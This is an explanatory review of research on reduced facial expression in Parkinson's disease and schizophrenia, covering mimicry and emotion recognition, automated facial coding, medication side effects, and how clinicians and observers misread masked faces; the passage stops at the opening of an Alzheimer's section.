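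### Does a stiff face make other faces harder to read?

When people see a smile, their own smiling muscles tense slightly within about 300 to 400 milliseconds, usually without their noticing. Psychologists call this facial mimicry. According to embodied simulation theory, it helps people recognise emotion because the brain links signals from these muscles to a feeling, which the observer then recognises in the other person. If the theory is right, people with hypomimia, whose faces move less, should find other people's faces harder to read.

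*Problems with Facial Mimicry Might Contribute to Emotion Recognition Impairment* argues that people may find emotions harder to recognise when they mimic other people's faces less. Healthy people who bit on a pen, which keeps the smiling muscles busy, became worse at recognising happiness, while people chewing gum did not. People whose frown muscles had been weakened by Botox read emotion from photographs of eyes less well than people who had received a filler, which leaves the muscles working. Patients with Parkinson's disease also mimic less. In one of the two studies that recorded their muscles, patients who mimicked more identified emotions faster. Across several studies, patients who expressed emotion better also tended to recognise it better, with an average correlation of 0.47.

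The main evidence against the idea comes from a study in Rome, *Altered Kinematics of Facial Emotion Expression and Emotion Recognition Deficits Are Unrelated* (Bologna, Berardelli and colleagues, 2016). The researchers taped 21 reflective markers to the faces of 18 patients and 16 healthy people, and used infrared cameras to track how far and how fast the markers moved as each person made the six expressions on request. The same people took the Ekman test. The patients' expressions were slower and smaller for all six emotions, but the patients were significantly worse than the healthy people only at recognising disgust, sadness and fear. Among the patients, the size and speed of the expressions did not correlate with the recognition scores. The researchers concluded that the two problems probably arise from separate mechanisms.

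That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. With only 18 patients, a true correlation of 0.47 would fail to reach significance about half the time, and more often after the researchers' correction for multiple tests. They also measured deliberate expressions, whereas mimicry is automatic, so a patient could do well at one and badly at the other.

Other findings count more heavily against the idea that reduced mimicry explains the deficit. The deficit is nearly the same for voices, where there is no face to copy. In the second muscle-recording study, patients frowned less than healthy people at angry faces but judged anger just as accurately. They hardly mimicked smiles and judged happy faces less accurately, but in other studies happiness is the emotion patients most often recognise normally.

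Bryson reports in *Emotional processing tied to facial recognition in Parkinson's* that researchers at the University of Milan-Bicocca tested whether people with Parkinson's disease struggle to recognise emotion because they cannot imitate the expressions they see. The researchers used expressions that carried no emotion, which patients should also have found difficult if imitation were the cause. The 22 patients did as well as the 24 healthy people, and patients with stiffer faces did no worse than the others. Groups this small could hide a modest deficit, but the result fits the rest of the evidence. Reduced mimicry may add a little to the problem, but it is unlikely to be the main cause.

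### Why a poor pose may not be a movement problem

In many studies of facial expression, patients copy a photograph or are told to "look angry", and software scores the result. The patient has to understand the instruction, work out which expression it calls for and move their face accordingly. The camera records only the movement, so a mistake in the first two steps can look like reduced expressivity.

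When people are asked to copy facial expressions, difficulty recognising an emotion can be mistaken for difficulty expressing it, and the effect can be large. Suppose everyone in the experiment by Muros and colleagues had perfect control of their face and copied whatever emotion they thought they saw. The healthy people would produce a fearful face 77% of the time and the patients 46% of the time. Software would measure a gap of 31 percentage points in expression that came entirely from recognition. In practice the gap would be smaller, because a person can copy raised eyebrows without knowing what they mean. When the instruction is spoken, the patient has no face to copy and has to remember what the emotion looks like.

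This may also explain why some studies found a correlation between expression and recognition and the Rome study did not. In one study that found a correlation of 0.48, patients both named the emotions in the Ekman photographs and imitated the photographs, so misreading a picture could lower their scores on both tasks. In Rome, examiners watched each attempt and rejected expressions that did not match the requested emotion, which removed many errors of understanding before the analysis. The patients' remaining expressions were still slower and smaller, so the movement problem in Parkinson's disease is not just a result of misunderstanding.

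Action units can help separate the two kinds of failure. If a patient understands a request to look sad but has a stiff face, the software should detect the right movements at low intensity, such as slightly lowered brows and lip corners. If the patient mistakes the sad face in the photograph for an angry one, the software should detect a clear movement of the wrong kind, such as a raised upper lip. A program that outputs only a sadness score would give both patients a low number.

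Researchers can also ask patients to name the emotion before posing it, or replace emotional instructions with physical ones such as "raise your eyebrows". Filming people's spontaneous reactions to a comedy requires no such instructions, but a patient who misreads the actors' faces may miss the joke and so smile less.

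## Schizophrenia: reduced expression without a matching loss of feeling

Psychiatrists noticed long ago that some people with schizophrenia describe strong feelings while their faces show little. Kring and colleagues (1993) tested this in *Flat Affect in Schizophrenia Does Not Reflect Diminished Subjective Experience of Emotion*. They showed emotional films to unmedicated patients and healthy people, then asked both groups what they had felt. Raters watched videos of the viewers' faces and used the Facial Expression Coding System to record whether each expression was positive or negative and how strong it was. The patients' faces showed much less positive and negative emotion than the healthy people's faces, but the patients reported feeling as much.

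Nobody had to pose expressions in this experiment, so patients could not do badly by misunderstanding an instruction. Current medication also could not have stiffened their faces. But the only evidence of what patients felt was their own reports, and someone who felt nothing might still say that a sad film was sad.

Kring and Neale (1996), in *Do Schizophrenic Patients Show a Disjunctive Relationship Among Expressive, Experiential, and Psychophysiological Components*, therefore also measured skin conductance, which does not depend on words. It rises when arousal makes people sweat slightly. The patients again showed less emotion on their faces than healthy people and reported as much, but their skin conductance reacted more strongly. This counts against the idea that the films left them unmoved. It is weaker evidence about particular emotions, because skin conductance does not distinguish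 pleasure from fear and the patients reacted more strongly to every film. Some of the reaction could have been general tension.

### How much feeling remains

Small studies that find similar reported feelings may miss a modest difference. *Emotional Experience of People With Schizophrenia and People at Risk for Psychosis* (2024) pooled 111 laboratory studies, covering 2,848 people with schizophrenia, 877 people at risk of psychosis and 3,188 healthy people. The first two groups combined felt slightly less positive than healthy people about pleasant material such as pictures (g = −0.19), which puts their average below about 58% of healthy people. They also felt more negative about pleasant material (0.52) and neutral material (0.55). They felt slightly more negative about unpleasant material (0.22), but also slightly more positive about it (0.23).

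Based on these figures, patients' feelings are more mixed than other people's and only slightly less pleasant. A comedy might leave a patient both amused and uneasy, and a single valence score cannot represent both feelings, even if the patient's face shows them.

Pleasure was lower in patients with worse negative symptoms. Negative symptoms include blunted affect, so patients with the least expressive faces may feel less pleasure than other people. But negative symptoms also include poor motivation, and the pooled result does not show which symptom is associated with lower pleasure.

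How much pleasure patients report also depends on what they are asked. Earlier meta-analyses, summarised by Yan, Cao and colleagues (2012) in *Trait and State Positive Emotional Experience in Schizophrenia*, found that patients reported about as much pleasure as healthy people in the laboratory but a lower capacity for pleasure in general. *A New Perspective on Anhedonia in Schizophrenia* (anhedonia is a loss of pleasure) separates reports of current feelings from reports of feelings at other times. People can directly report how they feel about a film they have just watched, but to say whether they usually enjoy films, they have to rely on memory and on their opinion of themselves, both of which years of illness can make more negative.

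Patients may also enjoy things without looking forward to them. *Mechanisms Underlying Motivational Dysfunction in Schizophrenia* describes a study in which patients and healthy people rated their activities over a week. Both groups took similar pleasure in what they were doing, but patients expected less pleasure from future activities, such as eating dinner. A man who never suggests going out and hardly smiles when his sister takes him to a café may still be enjoying the coffee. His expression and lack of initiative could mislead her, so she would do better to ask him while he is drinking it.

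### A three-minute conversation

People usually show emotion to someone, but Kring's participants were reacting to films. The 2026 study by Ivančík and colleagues in Bratislava, Slovakia, used a three-minute conversation instead. Each participant pretended to be getting to know a classmate on a language course, played by a research assistant of the same sex. FaceReader scored five frames a second, 900 in total, and the researchers averaged the scores. Participants then rated their feelings on a short questionnaire.

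| Average score | Schizophrenia | Autism | Neurotypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral expression (0 to 1) | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Valence of the face (−1 to 1) | −0.01 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Arousal of the face (0 to 1) | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Reported positive feeling | 14.8 | 13.6 | 16.8 |
| Reported negative feeling | 8.5 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

The people with schizophrenia differed significantly from the neurotypical adults on all three facial measures. The gap in facial valence was about 0.9 standard deviations. The gap in reported positive feeling was about half as large and was not significant. However, a comparison of 38 people with 39 would miss a true difference of that size about half the time. The data therefore fit a large loss of expression with a smaller loss of feeling at least as well as they fit a loss of expression alone.

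Facial scores did not correlate with reported feeling in schizophrenia, but autistic adults who reported more positive feeling had more positive and more active facial expressions (correlations of 0.52 and 0.50). Ivančík and colleagues interpret this as a closer match between feeling and expression in autism. However, the autistic group had only 16 people, and the researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested, so the contrast needs replication in a larger sample.

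Other differences between the groups could have affected the scores. The average age was 42 in the schizophrenia group, 25 in the autistic group and 35 in the neurotypical group, and the analysis did not adjust for age, sex or medication. Emotion software tends to make more mistakes on older faces, and some drugs stiffen the face. The research assistants knew each person's diagnosis and had instructions to be friendly, so they may not have treated everyone alike. The reported statistics also imply that only 78 of the 93 participants had usable facial scores.

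Schizophrenia and autism can both reduce facial expression, and doctors assessing an adult may have no record of early childhood, which would normally help them recognise autism. Doctors usually treat schizophrenia with antipsychotic drugs, which can cause weight gain, metabolic illness and lasting involuntary movements. Autism alone does not necessarily require these drugs, so an autistic adult misdiagnosed with schizophrenia may take them for years without needing them.

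FaceReader did not solve that problem in the Bratislava study, where autistic adults' facial scores fell between those of the other two groups and did not differ significantly from either. Clinicians also rated negative symptoms nearly the same in schizophrenia and autism.

### Which expressions change

Loss of expression varies among patients with schizophrenia. In *Reduced Emotional Facial Expression in Schizophrenia*, Riehle, Mehl and Lincoln (2018) compared 18 patients who had blunted affect and reduced speech with 30 patients who did not, and with 39 healthy people, during a friendly role-play. The patients with blunted affect and reduced speech showed far fewer positive expressions than the healthy people (d = −1.21) and fewer than the other patients (d = −0.82). Both patient groups showed fewer negative expressions than the healthy people, by about the same amount.

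Observers who watched the role-plays were less willing to meet the patients with blunted affect again, and the patients' lack of positive expressions statistically accounted for much of that reluctance. A still face can therefore leave a patient with less company, even when the patient would have enjoyed it.

In *Computerized analysis of facial expressions in serious mental illness*, Cowan, Masucci and colleagues (2022) got different results from ordinary clinical interviews with 59 outpatients. Of these, 36 had schizophrenia and most of the others had depression or bipolar disorder. Clinicians rated blunted affect as absent in 28 patients, questionable in 11 and at least mild in 20. FaceReader scored the first and last five minutes of each interview. For each of six emotions, the researchers calculated the average intensity over the whole recording, as well as the number of separate expressions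 and their average length and strength.

Patients with higher ratings of blunted affect looked surprised less often and less strongly, with correlations between −0.31 and −0.38. Their angry expressions lasted longer. When the researchers analysed all the emotions together, longer sad expressions and more frequent fearful ones were also associated with higher ratings. Happy expressions were only weakly related to the ratings.

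Surprise may matter because it shows that a listener is engaged. A patient who smiles several times but never raises their eyebrows at an unexpected question may strike a clinician as having blunted affect. Smiles may matter less in an interview about symptoms and hospital stays because patients have little reason to smile.

The evidence is stronger for surprise than for the negative emotions. Surprise predicted the ratings in three of the four combined analyses, whereas anger, sadness and fear each predicted them in only one. FaceReader could analyse just 53% of the frames on average, because clinicians had made the videos for other purposes and in varying light. The longer spells of anger may be partly an artefact. If a patient's brows sit low at rest, the program may score the resting face as slightly angry, and a face that hardly moves will keep that score for a long time.

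The two studies' findings are more compatible than they seem, because Riehle and colleagues compared patients with healthy people and found fewer negative expressions in patients, while Cowan's group compared more and less blunted patients with one another. The settings also differed, and a friendly role-play gives people few reasons to look sad or angry. Other research also finds that positive expression is reduced most. According to *Stability of Facial Affective Expressions in Schizophrenia*, the expressions that remain are mainly negative, and contempt is the most frequent. FaceReader's valence formula leaves contempt out, so it would miss this change.

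Researchers have also looked for changes before the illness begins. *Computerized assessments of emotional expression and emotional reactivity predict negative symptoms* compared 101 people at high risk of psychosis with 41 healthy people, using the first ten minutes of video interviews. The high-risk group showed more disgust (g = 0.40), but no other emotion differed between the groups. The difference in disgust was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for sex, age and antipsychotic use and corrected for the number of tests. Participants who showed less fear and surprise tended to have higher clinical ratings of reduced expression, but this correlation was weak (−0.22) and also not significant after correction.

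In the same study, people who looked happier had worse problems with motivation and pleasure. Happy expressions explained a further 8.9% of the variation in those problems, beyond what sex, age and emotional reactions to pictures explained. The researchers suggest that some of the smiles were polite or learned and did not reflect pleasure. A program that treated every smile as a sign of wellbeing could rate some of the people with the worst problems as the happiest.

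Differences between interviewers also accounted for 11% to 21% of the variation in happy, surprised and neutral expressions and in valence. A patient may therefore smile more at one appointment than at the next because the interviewer was warmer.

### Unclear expressions and reduced movement

A face can move a good deal and still be hard to read. Hamm, Pinkham and colleagues (2014), in *Dimensional Information-Theoretic Measurement of Facial Emotion Expressions in Schizophrenia*, measured this in 28 patients and 26 healthy people. The researchers first asked each person to describe events that had made them happy, sad, angry, afraid or disgusted, and later read the accounts back while filming their face. Software scored 15 action units in each frame, and the researchers calculated two quantities from the scores:

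ambiguity = H(Y|X)

distinctiveness = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

X is the emotion in the story and Y is the movement of the face. H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability that is 0 for something that never varies and 1 bit for a fair coin toss. H(Y) is the unpredictability of the face across all the stories, and H(Y|X) is its average unpredictability within each emotion. Ambiguity is high if the face keeps changing during stories about one emotion, and distinctiveness is high if the face differs from one emotion to the next.

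Suppose three people each hear a happy story and a sad story of equal length:

| Face during the stories | H(Y) | Ambiguity | Distinctiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles at the happy story, frowns at the sad one | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Smiles half the time and frowns half the time in both | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stays neutral throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third people both have a distinctiveness of 0, so an observer could not tell from either face which story was playing, but only the third person is flat in the ordinary sense.

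The patients' expressions were less distinctive than healthy people's (d = 0.83) and more ambiguous (d = 0.93). Reduced movement alone should have made their expressions less ambiguous. Human raters who did not know the diagnoses also saw a larger difference in inappropriate expression (0.92) than in flatness (0.57). Many of these patients therefore resembled the second person in the table more than the third. The participants listened in silence because speech moves the mouth too much for the method to handle, so the result may not apply to conversation.

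*Behavioral measures of psychotic disorders* (2024) used FaceReader to compare the behavior during interviews of 39 people with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder, a related illness with prominent mood symptoms, 46 people with other psychotic disorders, and 108 people who had never had psychosis. Neutral and happy expressions, facial arousal and head position varied less in the first group than in people without psychosis. Patients who react little to questions may vary less during an interview but still produce muddled expressions when a story about their own life moves them.

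Together, the measures had an AUC of 0.79 for separating schizophrenia from no psychosis. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random patient above a random person from the comparison group, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was only 0.66 for separating schizophrenia from other psychotic disorders, which suggests that reduced variation accompanies psychosis in general, not just schizophrenia.

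*Computerized analysis of facial expression reveals objective indices of blunted facial affect* (Cowan, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) describes a program trained on videos from patients' daily lives to predict clinicians' ratings of blunted affect. It matched the ratings with 80–82% accuracy. The most useful features were the direction of the head, eye movement and some mouth movements. Clinicians' ratings of facial expression may therefore partly reflect whether a patient looks down or away.

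Whether 80% is impressive depends on how many patients had blunted affect. If about a third did, as among the 59 outpatients, a program that always answered "not blunted" would be right about 66% of the time. The actual program learned from clinicians' ratings, so it would reproduce any consistent mistakes in them.

Expression in daily life may be closer to normal than it looks in a clinic. Cowan, Strauss and colleagues (2022) collected videos and short surveys over six days from 33 outpatients with schizophrenia and 31 healthy people. The patients showed about as much positive and negative emotion as the healthy people, and did not need stronger feelings to show it. But the healthy people's expressions varied more with how much they wanted company. If that result holds, some blunting reflects how patients respond, or fail to respond, to other people, and it would be most visible in an interview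 with a stranger.

### Drugs that stiffen the face

Antipsychotic drugs reduce hallucinations and delusions mainly by blocking dopamine receptors. Parts of the brain that start and control movement also need dopamine, so the drugs can cause symptoms much like those of Parkinson's disease, which destroys cells that supply dopamine. These symptoms include a still face. The drug effect, called drug-induced parkinsonism, usually appears within weeks or months of starting a drug or raising the dose, and in most patients it fades after they stop taking the drug.

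Long-term treatment can also cause tardive dyskinesia, in which the lips, tongue or jaw move involuntarily. Software may score these movements as expressions, so a patient's face could appear more emotional because of a side effect.

Drugs cannot fully explain blunted affect, since the patients Kring studied in 1993 were not taking any. In the role-play study by Riehle and colleagues, patients with and without blunted affect were taking similar doses. Hamm and colleagues excluded patients with marked stiffness, tremor or involuntary facial movements and still found large differences from healthy people.

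Medication could still have a large effect on a particular patient's expression. The same dose can leave one person's face unchanged and make another's rigid. Studies that exclude patients with obvious side effects also provide little information about those patients, whom clinics still have to treat. Kring and Earnst (1999), in *Stability of emotional responding in schizophrenia*, described the effect of medication on expression as unclear. Cowan and colleagues could not examine it in their 59 outpatients, although they cited earlier laboratory work in which antipsychotics did not affect facial expression.

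Mistaking the cause of reduced expression can lead to the wrong treatment. Suppose a psychiatrist raises a woman's antipsychotic dose because she is hearing voices, and a month later FaceReader scores her face as neutral 70% of the time, up from 50%. If the psychiatrist thinks her schizophrenia is getting worse and raises the dose again, her face may become stiffer. If the drug is the cause, a lower dose or a different drug would be more likely to help. Similarly, if antipsychotics stiffen the face of an autistic adult misdiagnosed with schizophrenia, the stiffness would seem to confirm the diagnosis.

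Clinicians have information that a camera pointed at the face does not capture. They can bend the patient's arm to feel for stiffness, look for a tremor, watch the patient walk and check when the dose last changed. A recording made before treatment would also help by showing how much the patient's face moved without the drug. Some patients will have both problems, and the psychiatrist may have to change the dose and see whether the face moves more to learn how much the drug contributes.

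## Parkinson's disease: a movement disorder that looks like an emotional one

Parkinson's disease stiffens the face for much the same reason antipsychotic drugs do. In 1860, the French neurologist Jean-Martin Charcot wrote about the "masked face" of people with the disease. According to Bianchini and colleagues, the British neurologist William Gowers later described their look as "anxious and fixed, unchanged by any play of emotion", attributing an emotion to a face that did not move.

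Estimates of how many patients develop hypomimia vary widely. *Stigma and social symptoms in Parkinson's disease* (Gaiera, O'Shea and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 39% to 65%, while *Automated video-based assessment of facial bradykinesia in de-novo Parkinson's disease* cites an estimate of up to 92%. The higher figure covers the whole course of the illness and comes from clinicians' ratings on a coarse scale.

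### How the disease stills the face

In Parkinson's disease, dopamine cells die in the substantia nigra, a small area deep in the brain. These cells supply dopamine to the basal ganglia, a group of structures that help the cortex start movements and set their speed and size. With less dopamine, movements become slow and small, and they shrink further with repetition. When patients repeat a syllable, for example, the area around the mouth moves more slowly and less than it should. Bianchini and colleagues cite brain-scan studies in which patients who had lost more of their dopamine supply also had stiffer faces. Patients with stiffer faces also tend to have slower, more rigid limbs.

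As the facial muscles become less active, the eyes look wider open, the folds between the nose and mouth flatten, and the lips may part by themselves. Parkinson's disease usually affects one side of the body more than the other, but the face tends to stiffen on both sides. Only about 5% of patients have a mask-like expression on just one side of the face, according to *Investigating smiling asymmetries in Parkinson's disease through the whistle–smile reflex*.

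Blinking gives the clearest evidence of where the fault lies. Patients blink less often from an early stage, but their eyelids close and open almost normally, with a longer pause in between. They also still blink by reflex, so the brainstem circuit that produces the reflex must still work. The fault is therefore most likely in the signals from the basal ganglia that prompt spontaneous blinks. The effects of treatment fit this explanation. Dopamine drugs at least partly restore the blink rate, and deep brain stimulation speeds up spontaneous blinking without changing the reflex.

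Dopamine loss may not fully explain hypomimia. Two studies found that patients with stiffer faces also did worse on cognitive tests, and Bianchini and colleagues suggest that higher brain functions play some part. But facial stiffness and cognitive problems both tend to worsen as the disease advances, which could produce the association without any direct link between them.

### Why spontaneous expressions suffer most

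*Problems with Facial Mimicry Might Contribute to Emotion Recognition Impairment* attributes the loss of spontaneous expression to damage in one loop between the basal ganglia and the cortex. This loop controls habitual movements, which people make without deciding to, and Parkinson's disease damages it more than the other loops. Smiling on request can rely more on the motor cortex.

A test that takes a few seconds shows both deliberate and spontaneous movement. If a doctor asks a healthy person to whistle, the person often smiles spontaneously straight afterwards, probably because the request seems odd in a medical examination. In the whistle–smile study, researchers in Rome and Cincinnati filmed 50 patients and 22 healthy people, cropped the videos to the mouth and showed them to four specialists. At least three of the four saw a smile in 44% of the patients and 72% of the healthy people.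 The specialists agreed with each other far more (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.66 for the patients) than the neurologists who scored resting faces in the study by Cannavacciuolo and colleagues, probably because it is easier to say whether a smile occurred than to grade stillness.

The test is unreliable for individuals, since more than a quarter of the healthy people did not smile either. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In an earlier study by the same group, almost 80% of patients did not smile, compared with 56% in this one.

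Parkinson's disease also impairs deliberate expressions, though studies disagree about how much. *Disturbance of spontaneous and posed facial expressions in Parkinson's disease* (Simons, Ellgring and Smith Pasqualini, 2003) compared 22 patients with 22 healthy people. The patients posed emotional expressions as well as the healthy people did but were worse at copying movements of specific facial muscles. *Emotional and nonemotional facial expressions in people with Parkinson's disease* (Simons, Smith Pasqualini and colleagues, 2004) found that 19 patients had more trouble than 26 healthy people with both tasks. For *Facial Expressions and Parkinson's Disease*, Madeley, Ellis and Mindham (1995) photographed people posing expressions, and viewers found the patients' expressions harder to identify.

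The studies may disagree partly because they define success differently. A posed smile can have the right shape and still be small and slow, as the patients' expressions were in the Rome experiment with reflective markers. A rater who judges only whether the expression is recognisable may count it as a success, while a camera that tracks speed would detect the slowness.

The 2003 experiment also had participants smell unpleasant odours and either hide or exaggerate their reaction. The patients showed less disgust to begin with, but they were also worse at hiding it. A patient may therefore fail to show pleasure at a present and also fail to hide distaste for a meal. Prenger, Madray and colleagues (2020), in *Social Symptoms of Parkinson's Disease*, suggest that patients struggle to hide reactions because they have difficulty switching away from an automatic response, as they also do in tasks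 that do not involve the face.

### Why the lower face may be hit harder

Clinicians generally find that hypomimia is worse in the lower half of the face. The proposed reason is that the brain controls the two halves differently. The primary motor cortex mainly controls the lower facial muscles, mostly those on the opposite side of the face. The upper muscles receive more signals from both sides of the brain and from other areas, including the medial frontal cortex, so the brow has more alternatives than the mouth if one source weakens. The same arrangement explains why a stroke that paralyses one side of the mouth often spares the forehead.

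This explanation is incomplete. The primary motor cortex matters more for deliberate movements than for spontaneous ones, so if its connections were the main weakness, posed smiles should suffer at least as much as spontaneous smiles. Parkinson's also affects movements of the upper face. Blinking is among the first to decline, and in *Assessment of Hypomimia in Parkinson's Disease* (Grover, Foltynie and colleagues, 2025), the raised cheek of a full smile was reduced more than the lip movement.

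Facial masking also disturbs how the parts of the face work together. For *Mapping spontaneous facial expression in people with Parkinson's disease*, Gunnery, Naumova and colleagues (2017) chose eight patients who differed in facial masking but had similar disease severity, cognition and depression scores. Each patient described a recent activity they had enjoyed. The researchers took the most expressive 20 seconds of each description and coded the action units by hand in each of its 600 frames.

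The patients with heavier masking made fewer facial movements, and these were shorter, weaker and less coordinated. One man used only three action units, while the most expressive woman used 12. In the most expressive man, the cheeks and lip corners rose and fell almost in step (a correlation of 0.95). Coordination matters because people read combinations of movements. An open mouth looks surprised with raised eyebrows but angry with a furrowed brow. With eight patients and no healthy group, the study shows how masking differs among patients better than it shows how far masking departs from normal.

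### On and off medication

Levodopa wears off between doses. Neurologists call the periods when it works well the "on" state and the periods when symptoms return the "off" state. The "on" state typically begins 60 to 90 minutes after a dose. The patients in the whistle–smile study and Gunnery's study were all on medication, so their facial stiffness was what remained after treatment.

Grover and colleagues filmed 30 patients on and off medication, along with 30 healthy people, as they watched an amusing clip and then talked about it. The program Affdex scored the cheek and lip movements of a smile. Healthy people moved both more than the patients did, whether or not the patients had taken their medication. The patients' scores did not differ significantly on and off medication (p = 0.085 for the cheeks and 0.486 for the lips), although their cheeks moved slightly more during speech when they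 were on it. The cheek result was close enough to the usual 0.05 threshold that a modest benefit remains possible.

Clinical ratings seem to show more benefit from the drug, as in the study that Bianchini and colleagues describe. Both findings may be right, because Grover and colleagues measured only smiles, whereas the clinical scale also covers parted lips and blinking. Blinking responds to dopamine.

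Like antipsychotics, levodopa can after long use cause involuntary movements that may be mistaken for expressions. One of Gunnery's eight patients had them, and the coders scored this patient's facial movements as if they were typical, except those made in speaking or swallowing. Facial movement can also change with each dose, so a patient filmed before her morning tablet and again two hours later may move her face more the second time even though her mood has not changed.

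### What patients feel

The evidence that people with Parkinson's disease still feel emotion comes largely from the work of Simons and her colleagues, whose patients found amusing videos about as funny as healthy people did. In their 2004 study, which also included conversations, patients showed less spontaneous expression across the situations, but how much their faces moved still depended on what they felt and on the social setting. Comparing a patient with their own earlier recordings may therefore be informative where comparing them with healthy people misleads.

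At the end of the 2003 experiment, each participant received an unexpected gift, and 73% of the patients smiled, compared with 84% of the healthy people. Only 36% of the patients gave a full smile with raised cheeks. A gap of 11 percentage points between groups of about 20 people could easily arise by chance, although Prenger and colleagues, who report these figures, describe the contrast as dramatic. They also give no figure for full smiles among the healthy people. The results are better evidence that most patients still smile when something pleases them, and that many of those smiles lack the movement around the eyes that observers take as a sign of real pleasure.

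Depression cannot account for all of the facial stillness. *Deficits in the Mimicry of Facial Expressions in Parkinson's Disease* (Livingstone, Vezer and colleagues, 2016) recorded facial muscle activity in 27 patients who were not depressed. When these patients saw happy faces, their smiling muscles responded later and more weakly than those of 28 healthy people. In the whistle–smile study, the patients had more symptoms of depression than the healthy people, but those who smiled after whistling had about as many as those who did not.

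### When a still face does mean low mood

Experiments on amusement support Prenger and colleagues' claim that masking does not reduce patients' ability to feel emotion, but the claim is too strong to apply to every patient. Depression, anxiety and apathy are common in Parkinson's disease and can begin years before the diagnosis. Gaiera and colleagues note that depression and apathy may themselves reduce expression and lead people to withdraw from company. A man who does not smile at his grandchildren may be delighted with them but unable to show it, or he may be depressed or have lost interest in them.

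The laboratory studies provide little evidence about the second and third possibilities. Livingstone and colleagues excluded depressed patients, and researchers often exclude people with dementia, as in the whistle–smile study. The most apathetic patients are also unlikely to volunteer. The finding that feeling is largely preserved therefore applies best to patients without depression, dementia or severe apathy.

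A still face is weak evidence of depression, because masking is also common in patients who are not depressed. Suppose 40 of 100 patients are depressed, and a still face appears in 80% of the depressed patients and 60% of the others. Then 32 depressed patients and 36 others have still faces, so seeing a still face raises the probability of depression only from 40% to 47%. Tickle-Degnen, Saint-Hilaire and colleagues (2014), in *Emergence and evolution of social self-management of Parkinson's disease*, also warn that the slowed movement of depression, apathy or cognitive decline can be mistaken for masking.

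In Parkinson's disease, asking questions is a better way to detect depression than looking at the patient's face. The short Geriatric Depression Scale has 15 yes-or-no questions, and a score of 5 or more suggests depression. The answers depend on the patient's memory and willingness to talk, but not on the facial muscles.

### How clinicians misread the masked face

*Behind the Mask of Parkinson's* (Bochnak, 2010) describes a video that Linda Tickle-Degnen, a professor of occupational therapy at Tufts University, uses in her work. In it, a man with Parkinson's disease talks about a wedding he attended. What he says is ordinary, but his voice and manner are flat, and a viewer could easily conclude that he had not enjoyed himself.

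In a 2011 experiment, Tickle-Degnen, Zebrowitz and Ma tested how far such impressions affect professionals. They showed 159 clinicians and 125 students from the United States and Taiwan videotaped interviews with 24 American and Taiwanese patients. Half the videos showed patients with moderate facial masking, and the rest showed patients with more expressive faces. The viewers rated statements about each patient's character and about activities the patient might like. They judged the patients with more masking to be more depressed, less sociable, less socially skilled and less mentally capable.

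WYSO's *Doctors may misread expressions when seeing a Parkinson's patient* (2011) notes that such an impression could lead to a wrong diagnosis of depression. A patient might then take an antidepressant for a movement problem. An unjustified impression of low mental ability could do as much harm, for example if a doctor explains a treatment to the patient's daughter instead of the patient. However, the experiment did not track any decisions, and viewers who cannot question a patient can judge by little except appearance.

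Experience helps somewhat. In another study, 30 novice and 50 expert practitioners watched clips of six patients and judged how extraverted each one was. The researchers compared these judgements with a personality questionnaire. Both groups relied too heavily on the mask, and the novices did so more. Simpson, McMillan and Reeve (2013), in *Reformulating Psychological Difficulties in People with Parkinson's Disease*, add that experts were less likely than novices to misjudge neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and low mood. But only two of the 80 practitioners came from medicine, and most of the others were physical or occupational therapists, so the study gives little idea of how well neurologists do.

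Software that infers a patient's feelings should be compared with people like these, since it could make mistakes and still do better than the people who now make the judgement. These results don't allow that comparison, because they show how far masking shifts people's ratings, not how many patients people misjudge. A fair test would give software and clinicians the same videos and check both against what the patients said they felt. It should also include clinicians who can talk to the patient, as they normally do.

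### How other people respond, and why women fare worse

Strangers form similar impressions. In one experiment, 59 healthy older people watched 24 clips, each 20 seconds long, of patients who varied in masking and abnormal body movement. They expected less warmth and support from patients with more of either. In another experiment, 20 healthy people rated clips with sound and found patients less socially desirable than healthy speakers.

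The voice can also lose its expression, so hearing patients speak does not necessarily correct the impression. Thirty young adults who heard recordings judged 15 patients to be less interested, involved, happy and friendly than 13 healthy speakers, although the patients' speech was easy to understand. The listeners did not know that any of the speakers were ill, so they were reacting to how the patients sounded, not to their diagnosis.

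Masking seems to harm people's impressions of women more than of men. Medical Xpress (2011) reports that the bias in the experiment with American and Taiwanese practitioners was stronger against women, particularly American women. In a separate study, 58 older adults said how much they would like to get to know six women and six men with Parkinson's disease. Heavier masking made them less interested in the women and less likely to see them as supportive, but did not affect their ratings of the men. Tickle-Degnen and colleagues attribute this to the social expectation that women be expressive and men stoic.

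That explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from few patients. With only three women in each masking group, one unusually likeable or unlikeable woman could shift the result. The observers averaged about 76 years old, and younger people may have different expectations. However, women's own reports support the explanation. Among 90 patients, those who described their masking as more severe felt more stigma and had a lower quality of life, and the link with stigma was stronger in women.

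People tend to interpret the reduced facial expression of Parkinson's disease negatively. *Emotional cues from expressive behavior of women and men with Parkinson's disease* lists sadness, hostility and a complete lack of emotion among the usual mistakes. In a 2025 discussion published by the Michael J. Fox Foundation, Jim McNasby, who has the disease, said that people who see his masked face think he is uninterested in what they are saying or, at worst, angry or disappointed.

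These reactions may eventually make the mistaken impression true. Gaiera and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of stigma and propose a cycle in which people misread a patient, the patient feels judged and avoids company, and isolation leads to depression and anxiety. Most of the studies found that depressed patients reported more stigma, but depression could also make people more likely to feel judged. In a three-year study of 224 Chinese patients with early-stage disease, depression was the only factor that predicted self-stigma, which suggests that depression contributes to at least some of the stigma patients feel.

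A patient's emotions are easier to misread in a medical appointment. Prenger and colleagues note that a neurologist has at most 30 to 60 minutes to cover movement, thinking and social life, and may rely on the patient's manner to judge how things are going. Patients with masking and slow speech need longer to make themselves understood, so a relative sometimes answers for them. This saves time but loses the patient's own account, which is the best evidence of what the patient feels. Simpson and colleagues cite research showing that carers often misjudge patients' feelings. *Parkinson's disease* (2021) advises nurse practitioners to ask about pleasant events as well as problems, which gives patients a chance to say what has made them happy.

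## Alzheimer's disease: expression that changes in conflicting directions

Studies disagree about whether Alzheimer's disease increases or reduces facial movement. Parkinson's disease reduces it, and researchers disagree mainly about how much.

### Fewer expressions or more

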